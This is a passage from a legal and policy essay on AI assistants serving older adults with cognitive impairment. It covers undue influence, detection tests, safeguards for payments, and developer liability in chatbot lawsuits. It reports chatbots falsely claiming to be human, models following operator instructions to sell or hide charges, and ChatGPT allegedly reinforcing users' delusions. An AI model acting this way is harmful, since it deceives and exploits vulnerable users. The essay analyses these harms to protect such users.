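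Developers can also argue that persuasion is an ordinary part of selling. English judges have long said that a person making a will may be led but not driven, and the same applies to a shopper won over by a good salesman. In Salvi and colleagues' study, few of the buyers whom a chatbot had persuaded gave up their book after learning about the sponsorship. If such selling were undue influence, much advertising would be too.

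This is a good argument against treating persuasiveness as enough, but it is weaker when the user depends on the assistant, because she no longer treats its recommendations as sales talk. Figueroa wants a clear line between commercial and non-commercial conversation, and would ban undisclosed promotion in exchanges that users experience as friendship or care. He worries that people lower their guard in these exchanges. A doctor who earned a secret commission on a medicine would cause the same problem, even if he recommended it politely.

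### What applies as law and what only guides

The claim against Ruth's nephew needs less new law than the other version. A court would have to understand how he used the assistant, but it could judge him by the rules it applies to any relative who arranges an old woman's finances for his own benefit.

Applying the presumption to the developer in version A would be a modest extension of the law. The court would have to accept that trust in an assistant can be trust in the company behind it. *Bundy* supports this, and so does the argument that a company should not escape a duty by replacing its staff with software. The presumption should apply to the developer only when the user relied on the assistant for the decision, ordinary motives do not explain the transaction, and the developer stood to gain from it. A wider rule would threaten sales in which nobody abused anyone's trust, and could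 make developers refuse to help older users with money.

The bank's duties are only a guide for the developer in version B. The developer has no contract for a court to set aside, so binding duties would need a different legal basis. Until there is one, the developer can still follow the bank's example and respond to simple outward signs.

The Californian factors are also a useful guide where there is no transaction to undo. In Wongbandue's case, the relevant facts would include his reported confusion, the check mark beside Billie's name and the affection in its messages. The factors do not set an exact limit on acceptable warmth for developers, because the legislature left that judgment to courts, which review all the facts afterwards. Huntington's account of attachment likewise gives lawmakers a reason to regulate how companions treat their users, including those who lose no money, but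 it does not give Ruth a claim for her $60,000.

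## Turning the legal and clinical tests into assistant design

Developers can turn each legal and clinical test into a behaviour and check whether the assistant shows it. They cannot copy the tests directly, because a court reviews one past transaction and hears evidence from both sides, while an assistant has to respond during the conversation, usually with only the user's word for what is going on.

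| Standard | What the assistant would do | How a developer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| People must presume that an adult has capacity | Answer fully, even if the user seems forgetful | Run the same conversation with and without repeated questions, and compare the answers |
| Capacity concerns one decision at one time | Add checks as a decision becomes costlier and harder to undo | Vary the sum, then vary only the user's age; only the sum should change the checks |
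| A capable person shows four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice | Ask the user to explain an important choice in her own words | Use some simulated users who understand the choice and others who only repeat phrases |
| Independent advice helps to show that a decision was free | Offer contact with a person who has no stake | Have the user suggest an adviser who would profit, and see whether the assistant points this out |
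| A transaction needs explaining if a trusted party gains from it | Recommend nothing that pays the developer or whoever wrote the instructions | Switch the payment on and off, and compare the recommendations |

No trial seems to have tested an assistant that does all of this with people who have MCI or dementia, so the table is a proposal.

The presumption of capacity rules out an assistant that estimates each user's impairment and restricts anyone who seems confused, for example by refusing to discuss investments or sending her to her family. Meng and colleagues interviewed people with mild impairment, who resented such restrictions. They cite an argument for the "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks.

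The argument for restriction is that most people with MCI don't know they have it, so they cannot ask for protection. If software could reliably detect MCI, it might protect people whose impairment nobody else has noticed.

### How well software can detect cognitive decline

Cognitive decline can change how people talk. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* lists signs such as slower speech, longer pauses, repetition, trouble finding words and heavier use of pronouns. A voice assistant could listen for all of these, and a chatbot could look for some of them in what a user types.

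The sensitivity of such a test is the share of impaired people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unimpaired people it does not flag. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) pooled studies that used speech to distinguish people with MCI from unimpaired people, and found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77%. Many of the studies were small, and one included just 13 people with MCI.

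Typing speed gave much better results in a single study. *Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Park, 2024) reports on 111 older South Koreans who used a special smartphone keyboard for a month. Those with MCI averaged 1.35 seconds between releasing one key and pressing the next, compared with 0.62 seconds for the others. A cutoff of 0.88 seconds separated the groups with 97.9% sensitivity and 96.9% specificity. However, Park chose and tested the cutoff on the same people, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is. The study also excluded people with depression, strokes or impaired vision, who might type slowly for other reasons.

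The words people type to a chatbot seem to reveal less. *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) analysed typed interviews with 153 Americans aged 55 and over, who had first stated whether they believed they were experiencing cognitive decline. The best text-based method predicted that answer correctly for 23 of the 31 people in the test group (74.2%), while guessing "no" for everyone would have been right for 20. The answers were people's beliefs about themselves, not diagnoses.

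Tests can also fail when they are used on a new group of speakers. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, examined 70 measures of speech and language in four collections of recordings, three in Mandarin and one in English. For 59 of the measures, the difference between impaired and unimpaired speakers reversed direction between collections. For example, impaired speakers were silent for a larger share of the time than unimpaired speakers in three collections, but for a smaller share in the fourth.

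Lu and colleagues then trained a text-based model on three collections at a time and tested it on the remaining one. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random impaired speaker as more at risk than a random unimpaired one. The model scored 0.968 on the easiest collection and 0.520 on the hardest, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding a few of the more stable measures raised the worst score to 0.615, which is still poor.

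### Why many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate test raises many false alarms when most users are unimpaired. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 users are impaired and a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test would flag 80 of the impaired users and 90 of the 900 others, so only 47% of the 170 people flagged would be impaired. It would also miss 20 impaired people.

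The next table applies published accuracy figures to the same imaginary 1,000 users. The third row uses figures from *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* (Ashish and Turner, 2026).

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users it would flag | Impaired users among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative test | 80% | 90% | 170 | 80 (47%) |
| Speech, pooled studies (Jafari and colleagues) | 80% | 77% | 287 | 80 (28%) |
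| Questionnaire plus speech (Ashish and Turner) | 87.4% | 74.6% | 316 | 87 (28%) |
| Typing speed (Park) | 97.9% | 96.9% | 126 | 98 (78%) |

The share of the illustrative test's alarms that are correct depends on how many of the assistant's users are impaired. If 20% of users were impaired, two thirds of the alarms would be correct. In a general chatbot where 2% of users were impaired, only 14% would be correct.

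Ashish and Turner tested their method on 1,817 people, 7.9% of whom said a health professional had told them they had mild cognitive impairment, a memory problem, Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Only 22.7% of the people it flagged had reported such a diagnosis. Some of the others may have had an undiagnosed impairment, so the test may be better than this figure implies. But people who know their diagnosis are more likely to report memory problems in a questionnaire, which makes the test look better than it is.

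In the same study, a 12-item questionnaire alone did slightly better than speech recordings alone (AUC 0.792 against 0.751). A developer that wants to know about a user's memory may therefore learn as much by asking her openly as by analysing her voice.

False alarms would probably affect some groups more than others. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) warns that the usual datasets may not reflect real populations, in which depression, low literacy, hearing loss and multilingual speakers are common. A woman speaking her second language may pause and search for words without being cognitively impaired. An assistant that restricted her for this would discriminate against her, and one that treated age as a sign of impairment would discriminate against healthy older people.

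Detection also requires surveillance. Park's participants agreed to let an app record the timing of their keystrokes in the background. A developer that did this to every user without asking would be collecting medical evidence about people who only wanted help with an email. A dishonest seller could use the developer's estimates to find customers with failing judgment.

These tests may become more accurate, but even a correct positive result would not show that Ruth cannot decide about the annuity, because many people with MCI can make such decisions. Screening is easier to defend when the user asks for it and receives the result herself, with advice to see a doctor.

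An assistant can still respond to confusion about the matter at hand. If Ruth writes that she can withdraw her $60,000 at any time, and later that the insurer will keep it for ten years, she has misunderstood something about the annuity. The assistant should clear this up without trying to work out whether she has dementia.

### Checks that depend on the decision

It is simpler to give every user the same checks before a high-stakes decision. A $60 electricity bill would need none, while a $60,000 payment to a new recipient would need several, especially if it used up most of the user's savings or was hard to reverse. The developer would not have to guess who is impaired, and a healthy 40-year-old would get the same questions as Ruth. This answers most of the objections about age discrimination and surveillance. The checks would somewhat inconvenience people who do not need them, which seems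 acceptable if such payments are rare.

*Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* (London, Razin and colleagues, 2023) similarly suggests that people should keep doing complex tasks themselves until an assistant is highly reliable, and that the required reliability should rise with the risk. An assistant might therefore be ready to remind Ruth about a bill long before it is ready to choose an annuity for her.

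London and colleagues also explain why more checking is not always better. In their example, a doctor has been urging a patient called Ann for some time to see a dietitian. When the doctor brings up sweets again, Ann replies, "what do I have to lose?" She means that she agrees to see the dietitian, but an assistant that summarised only the literal words would leave this out.

The assistant could ask Ann to check each summary, but checking would require the memory and attention that the assistant was supposed to replace, and might take more effort than the assistant saved her. Current models are much better at grasping implied meaning than those of 2023, but this problem remains whenever an assistant relies on the user to catch its mistakes. Developers should therefore have the assistant ask users to check only the few decisions where a mistake would be serious.

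Small decisions can add up, however. London and colleagues warn that an assistant may gradually change how a user lives because it supports some activities better than others. If it makes online shopping easy but cannot follow a conversation at a crowded party, she may shop more and go out less. They call this "unintended but undue influence", in a looser sense than the legal one. They recommend checking periodically whether the assistant supports the activities she values most, and offering her other help where it does not.

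They also want safeguards against outsiders who use an assistant for their own ends, such as a manufacturer whose device orders groceries only from its business partners. London and colleagues argue that such assistants should put the user's interests first, as a fiduciary must, because they would handle very private matters and users could not supervise them properly. They considered only people who buy and run their own assistant, which fits version A of Ruth's case but leaves out the nephew in version B.

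### What happens when Ruth asks for the transfer

Here is how an assistant with these safeguards might handle Ruth's request:

1. Ruth asks it to send $60,000 to the insurance company. It replies that it will help, and that it goes through a few points with everyone before a payment like this.
2. It tells her who stands to gain. In version A, it explains that its developer would earn a commission, so it will not advise her for or against this annuity. In version B, it tells her that her nephew wrote instructions about her money, and it ignores any instruction to praise the annuity or play down its charges.
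3. It explains in a few short sentences what she would hand over, what income she would receive and what early withdrawal would cost. It compares this with leaving the money in the bank, and gives her a note of the main points to keep.
4. It asks her to explain the purchase in her own words and to say whose idea it was. It also asks how she would pay for a carer next year. Ruth answers that she would just take the $60,000 back out, so the assistant explains the withdrawal charge in a different way and asks again.
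5. It offers to arrange a private call with someone who earns nothing from the sale, such as an adviser who charges a fixed fee. Ruth may suggest somebody else or decline.
6. It waits until the next day, unless a real deadline would make that costly. It then shows her the note and asks once, without arguing, whether she wants to go ahead.
7. If she understands the purchase and says yes, it sends the money, even if the annuity looks like a poor choice. If she says no, it drops the subject and records her decision.

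The record in the last step could help Ruth considerably. If she asks for the same annuity a week later, the assistant can remind her that she decided against it and why. It should not hold her to that decision, because she is free to change her mind.

Some people will find these questions paternalistic, since nobody quizzes a younger customer on the terms of an annuity. The questions are easier to justify if everyone gets them, if they help the user understand, and if they stop once she does. An assistant that kept questioning Ruth until she gave up would itself be pressuring her.

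The hardest case is when Ruth cannot explain the purchase after several attempts but still wants to make it. Someone who puts her freedom first could argue that the assistant is her tool and that she may be unable to use the bank's website without it. Someone more concerned with protecting her could reply that an assistant should not move most of a person's savings because of a request she does not understand.

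The second argument is stronger here because Ruth would not lose the power to decide. The assistant would decline only to make this payment itself. It would tell her so plainly and help her contact her bank or an independent adviser. It should not record that she lacks capacity, since it has not properly assessed it. A person who meets her may find that she understands the annuity well but struggles to type.

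These steps are better at finding misunderstandings than undue influence. A person can answer well and still be acting out of fear. The nephew could be sitting next to Ruth, telling her what to type. A final check also comes too late to undo six weeks of sales talk, so the rule against recommending products that pay the developer has to apply from the first conversation.

### How American brokers use trusted contacts and holds

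American brokers already deal with customers who may be making a transfer under someone's influence. Their rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit organisation that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) explains the two main safeguards.

Rule 4512 requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact when a customer opens an account. The firm can contact this person if it cannot reach the customer, worries about her health or suspects that someone is exploiting her. The trusted contact has no power to trade, withdraw money or make decisions for her. In a 2024 survey, 42% of investors said they had authorised a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021. About half of the rest were willing to.

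Rule 2165 lets a firm temporarily hold a transaction or withdrawal when it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting the customer or will try to. It covers everyone aged 65 and over, and younger adults who the firm reasonably believes have an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The first hold can last 15 to 25 business days. If the firm has reported the matter to a court or a state authority and still suspects exploitation, it can extend the hold to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. A state agency can ask for a longer hold.

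A firm that places a hold must notify the customer and the trusted contact within two business days, according to *FINRA's Expansion of Safeguards to Prevent the Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*. The rule permits holds but does not require them, even when a firm suspects exploitation.

Age alone never justifies a hold under the rule, which partly answers the objection that healthy people lose some control over their money when they turn 65. In August, FINRA (2026) also sent the SEC a separate proposal that would let firms delay a transaction for up to ten business days if they reasonably believed it involved fraud, whatever the customer's age or health. This is close to giving all of an assistant's users the same checks.

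The August proposals would also extend the longest hold under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days. Firms had complained that state investigators often did not finish before a hold expired. But a customer who was acting freely could then wait more than six months for her own money because of someone else's mistaken suspicion.

Congress is considering similar powers for mutual funds. *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions* (Almazora, 2026) reported on 19 November that the Senate had unanimously approved a bill that would let the funds freeze suspicious withdrawals by older investors.

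A developer could copy the trusted contact almost unchanged but should be much more cautious about holds, because brokers have a regulator, staff who can phone the customer and a route for reporting suspicions to state authorities. An assistant should probably delay only its own actions, and for days rather than months, so Ruth could still go to her bank in the meantime.

### When the trusted contact is the abuser

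The person closest to a user may be the one exploiting her. Rose Lakatosh would probably have named Roger Jacobs, the helper who took much of her money, as her trusted contact. Ruth's nephew, who set up her account, could easily have entered his own name.

Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*, a firm does not have to tell the trusted contact about a hold if it reasonably believes that this person is taking part in the exploitation. This exception helps only once the firm suspects him. If it calls him before then, he learns that somebody is asking questions and has time to prepare Ruth's answers.

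An assistant could follow stricter rules. It could ask Ruth to choose her contact herself, preferably when she is alone, and suggest that she name two people who do not depend on each other. Anyone who wrote the assistant's instructions or would gain from a payment could not act as the contact for that payment. The contact would have no power to approve or block a purchase. He would receive only the information he needed, perhaps a request to phone Ruth about a large purchase. Lee and colleagues found that older people already limit what they share with each helper.

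Requests to remove a contact are harder to handle. Ruth may have good reason to drop a nephew who bullies her, and she would not want the assistant to warn him. But an exploiter might persuade her to drop a daughter who has begun to ask questions. The assistant cannot always tell these situations apart. Telling the second contact about every change protects Ruth against isolation but gives her less privacy.

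A user with nobody else to name could choose a professional, such as a solicitor or someone at her bank. If Ruth says that her nephew frightens her, the assistant could give her the number of Adult Protective Services and offer to call for her. Reporting him without her agreement would be a much bigger step, because the assistant has heard only part of the story and a mistaken report could damage the relationship she depends on most.

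### Instructions that a user sets while well

Paternalism is less of a concern when the user chooses the limits herself. While she was well, Ruth could have told the assistant to wait three days before sending more than $5,000 to anyone new. She could also have asked it to phone a friend if she seemed about to change her will, and never to discuss her health with her nephew. Payments and requests would trigger these rules, so the assistant would not have to detect any decline.

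People also change their minds, and an instruction from five years ago may no longer reflect what Ruth wants. While she has capacity, she can make a new decision, so she must be able to cancel her instructions.

If she could cancel these limits instantly, an exploiter would only have to talk her into it. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to apply a stricter limit at once and a looser one only after the delay she chose. A three-day delay would cause her little trouble in most cases, but a delay of several months would hold her too long to a decision she made without knowing what she would later need.

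The assistant also has to check that the instructions are Ruth's own. In version B, the nephew could have written them and labelled them as her wishes. The assistant could read them back to her once or twice a year and ask whether they still suit her, which would fit the periodic checks London and colleagues recommend. Her agreement would not prove that nobody had influenced her, but the readings would give her regular chances to object.

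Many people would never set advance instructions. More than half of the investors in FINRA's survey had not authorised a trusted contact, although the rules require firms to ask for one. Advance instructions can therefore add to the standard checks but not replace them.

### What developers' published rules cover

Some leading developers publish rules for how their models should behave and revise them often. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lets businesses customise and restrict Claude but not turn it against its users' interests. It also forbids Claude to manipulate users through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, or to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

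These rules protect everyone, so they also protect vulnerable adults. An instruction from Ruth's nephew to hide the annuity's charges would conflict with the first rule, and Big sis Billie's answers to Thongbue Wongbandue would have broken the last one.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in December 2025, has separate principles for users under 18. Adults with dementia come under its general rules, which include prohibitions on sycophancy and manipulation. Treating them like other adults respects the presumption of capacity. But a general ban on manipulation does not specify when a model should ask Ruth for an explanation, how long it should wait before transferring her money, or whom it should call.

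Written rules are also weak evidence of how a model behaves, since the leading models that Salvi and colleagues tested readily followed instructions to sell. To show that its assistant would protect Ruth, a developer has to test it with instructions like her nephew's.

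## Developer liability under existing law

An injured user or a bereaved family would need a claim for damages, because setting aside a contract would not compensate them. Most chatbot lawsuits rest on negligence or product liability, and no court seems to have decided such a claim by a person with mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

### What a claimant must prove

In negligence, a claimant has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming her), that it breached this duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

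If Thongbue Wongbandue's family had sued Meta, they could have argued that a company whose chatbot invites people to visit owes them reasonable care, and that a careful company would not have let the chatbot claim to be human. Causation would have been harder to prove, because nobody knows why he fell. Californian courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, according to Ayanian in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*.

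In a strict product liability case, the claimant has to show that the product's design was unsafe or that it lacked an adequate warning, and that this defect harmed her. She does not have to prove that the company was careless. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Ayanian thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept such claims, because they have usually treated software as a service rather than a product.

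The ordinary-customer standard also fits people with cognitive impairment poorly. Meta could argue that an ordinary adult knows Billie is software. The family could reply that Meta offered Billie to everyone on Messenger, including confused users. It would be easier for the family to argue that the warning was inadequate, because it scrolled off the screen after a few messages.

Neither kind of claim suits Ruth's annuity well. Product liability generally covers injury and property damage, and courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless the defendant took responsibility for its advice or had some other special relationship with the claimant. Ruth would have a more conventional case if the assistant's bad advice put her in hospital than if it cost her $60,000.

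### What changes when the user mentions a diagnosis

A developer has to guard only against harm it could reasonably foresee. Two old English cases show how this rule applies to people with a disability.

In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen had laid a long-handled hammer across a pavement to guard a trench. Sighted people could see it, but a blind man with a white stick missed it, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable. About one person in 500 was blind, so the board should have expected blind pedestrians. Mild cognitive impairment affects far more than one in 500 older people, so the developer of a general chatbot would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an impaired user, even if she had not disclosed her impairment.

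*Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950) concerned a garage worker who was blind in one eye and lost the other when a metal chip flew into it. His employer knew about his blind eye but had not given him goggles. A majority of the judges held that the employer owed him more care than it owed a worker with two good eyes, because an accident would do him more harm.

Once a user tells an assistant about a stroke, the developer can no longer say it had no way of knowing about that particular person, and a court may expect more of it. But neither a stroke nor a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment shows that someone cannot make their own decisions, so reasonable care would mean giving simpler explanations, repeated warnings and truthful answers rather than refusing to discuss money.

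In negligence, it is usually enough that the developer should have known, so it is a weak defense that no employee read the message. The defense is weaker still if the assistant has a memory. ChatGPT has had one since 2024, switched on by default, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. If an assistant can remember a user's stroke and mention it in conversation, the developer would struggle to explain why the assistant could not also take more care with that user.

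Treating every disclosure as notice, however, could lead developers to make their assistants forget illnesses or discourage users from mentioning them. People who want a letter from the memory clinic explained might then lose that help. A court could limit this problem by asking how closely the disclosure was connected to the harm. Wongbandue mentioned his stroke and confusion in the same short exchange that led to the trip, which is a closer connection than if a user mentioned an old stroke while asking for a recipe.

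Some pending cases raise the question for other illnesses. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive. If that is true, the request would have revealed her condition. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them. In that case, a court would have to decide whether the delusions were enough warning without a diagnosis.

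### How an impaired adult's claim differs from a child's

| Issue | Child | Adult with MCI or dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the user | A developer can ask for or estimate an age | Impairment varies, and most people with MCI have no diagnosis |
| The user's own choice | Courts expect less judgment from a child | Courts presume that an adult can decide |
| Terms of service | A child can usually escape a contract because of age alone | An adult usually has to prove incapacity |
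| Cause of the harm | The family may point to a sudden change | The illness offers another explanation |
| Financial abuse | Few children have savings to lose | Elder-abuse statutes may apply |

A child's lawyers can also rely on more statutes than lawyers for an adult with dementia. Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a law that protects a group of people can itself prove carelessness towards them. In a case against Character.AI, a platform for companion chatbots, the judge allowed such a claim under a Florida statute on the exploitation of children, which would not help an adult with dementia.

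Damages for the death of a retired person are often low too, since he had no wages to lose and fewer years to live. His case is therefore less attractive to lawyers who are paid a share of the damages. The adult's claim is stronger mainly where he told the assistant about his impairment, or where medical records show that his judgment had failed by the time he relied on its advice.

### Rulings so far

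By 5 December 2026, American judges had made several rulings in chatbot cases, mostly on procedure. The most important came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). She accepted that the app could count as a product and that the defendants owed a duty sufficient for a negligence claim. She also let the mother sue Google as the maker of a component.

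A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the alleged facts are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits, and calls the product question still open. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

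| Case | What the judge decided | What the decision left open |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, May 2025 | Most claims could go ahead | Whether the allegations were true |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, February 2026 | Californian courts should handle a group of cases together | Every question of liability |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, April 2026 | A federal case did not have to wait for a related state case | Every question of liability |
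| A stalking victim's case, April 2026 | OpenAI had to keep a user's account suspended until a hearing in May | Whether it owed her damages |

In the last of these, a woman said that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already suspended his account when it learned of the danger. The order to keep the account blocked shows that a court may act quickly once a developer has a specific warning, but it was a temporary emergency measure.

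Even a claimant with a good case may recover little if the developer has no money. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and other assets. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If the assets are sold free of existing claims, claimants would mostly have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, any insurance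 or other defendants.

### Allegations that no court has decided

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* that the estate alleges ChatGPT told Soelberg he could trust nobody else and that his mother was watching him. The estate also accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous model despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

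Soelberg posted videos of some of the conversations, which show the chatbot agreeing that people were conspiring against him. The public excerpts contain no discussion of killing his mother, and her estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. Soelberg's estate has also sued, in federal court, over his suicide. OpenAI wanted that case to wait for the mother's, but the judge had "substantial doubt" that hers would settle every issue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

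The Adams case is relevant to dementia because of the claim that a chatbot turned someone against a relative who was looking after him. People who exert undue influence also do this to isolate their victims. Adams was old, but she never used ChatGPT, and her case is not about an impaired user.

The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) order consolidated the Adams case with others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths from eight of the twelve cases, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the main allegations are that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more similar suits,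 over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health.

Most of the litigation concerns minors or mental illness. Rulings on whether a chatbot is a product, or whether its developer owes users a duty, would apply equally to someone with dementia. Evidence about warning signs may be harder to apply. Developers already scan conversations for talk of suicide or violence, but those scans would not flag a man's plan to visit a friend or a woman's wish to buy an annuity.

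The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's advertisements present ChatGPT as trustworthy help with nearly everything, including health care, without disclosing that it can be wrong. A state lawsuit could suit people with failing memories, because the state can sue without waiting for a victim to notice the harm, remember it and find a lawyer. A win might change how OpenAI advertises but would not necessarily compensate any particular user.

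### The developer's defences

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that the mother's suit was like earlier failed suits over music, films and video games, and that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the argument. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the issue has come up again in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

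A free speech defence should be stronger for some of an AI companion's replies than for others. Adults have an interest in hearing its opinions or affectionate talk, and liability for these could make developers remove them for everyone. But American law gives little protection to misleading advertising, so a false statement about an annuity's charges would be hard to defend.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It fits chatbots badly because the developer's own software writes the replies. Claimants also try to avoid it by suing over a product's design. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again refused to let social media companies use it to escape such claims in November 2025. In version B, a developer could argue that the nephew provided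 the misleading content. Ruth could answer that he wrote only the instructions and the assistant wrote everything she read.

Developers also point to their terms of service. In a defamation case described by Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI relied on terms warning that ChatGPT was "not fully reliable". A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because of such warnings, but the user, a journalist, had not believed the false statement. A warning deserves less weight if the developer has reason to think that the user has forgotten it. In version B, the nephew set up the account, so Ruth may never have seen the terms.

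The last defence is that the user made her own choice. That should succeed if Ruth understood the charges and bought the annuity anyway. It fails to the extent that she acted on a false belief the assistant gave her, just as Big sis Billie misled its user by claiming to be real.

### Elder-abuse claims and the cases against banks

California's elder-abuse law is better suited to Ruth's financial loss. Section 15610.30 of the Welfare and Institutions Code protects people aged 65 and over against anyone who takes their property for a wrongful use, with intent to defraud, or by undue influence, and against anyone who assists. A successful claimant can also recover lawyers' fees, which makes smaller cases worth bringing.

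In version A, Ruth would argue that the developer itself had obtained her money by undue influence, or for a wrongful use that it should have known was likely to harm her. *Mahan v. Charles W. Chan Insurance Agency* (2017) is a helpful precedent. A California appeal court allowed an elderly couple in cognitive decline to sue insurance agents who had allegedly earned commissions by replacing the couple's life insurance with much more expensive cover. The court decided only that the claim could proceed, and the agents were human, but the conflict of interest was the same as in Ruth's case.

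In version B, the nephew is the main culprit, and the developer is liable only if it assisted him. Banks have faced many such claims after processing payments to swindlers. In *Das v. Bank of America* (2010), a daughter sued over her elderly father's transfers to a foreign lottery scam. The court held that a bank providing ordinary services assists financial abuse only if it actually knows about the abuse. It is not enough that its staff should have been suspicious. Federal judges in California have since applied the same test to other banks.

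The developer's servers might hold the nephew's instruction to hide the charges, which is better evidence than most banks see. But a court may well decide that a company does not know what none of its employees has read. That would discourage developers from searching for abusive instructions, because finding one could make them liable, while they would be safe if they never looked. A "should have known" test would remove the advantage of not looking, but it would also push developers, like banks, to question or block many honest transactions.

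### A duty to protect or warn

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) is about whether a developer should have to act when it sees a danger that somebody else has created. It starts from a California case about therapists. A patient had told staff at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They informed the campus police, who released him, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim. Lior counts 29 states that now impose a duty to protect or warn and 17 that only permit therapists to disclose a threat.

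She proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies, which would begin when automated systems flag a conversation as dangerous. The company might then have to restrict the account or alert the authorities or an emergency contact. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it.

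Lior admits that even trained therapists predict violence poorly, that violent talk is common online and that many alarms would be false. The victim may be impossible to identify. A broad duty to warn could lead companies to spy on users, or to stop monitoring them to avoid learning of threats, though she expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

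For people with dementia, the obvious person to warn may again be the abuser. OpenAI began letting adults name a trusted contact in May 2026, but the announcement Rinkerman quotes mentions only signs of self-harm, so the feature would not alert anyone to Ruth's annuity.

A Tarasoff duty is also unnecessary where the assistant itself creates the danger. Wongbandue's family could base a claim on the chatbot's false answers without having to argue that Meta should have predicted his behaviour and phoned his wife. Lior's proposal is more useful in version B, where the danger comes from the nephew, but a court would have to extend it from violence to theft.

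### Why redress is hard to find in the UK

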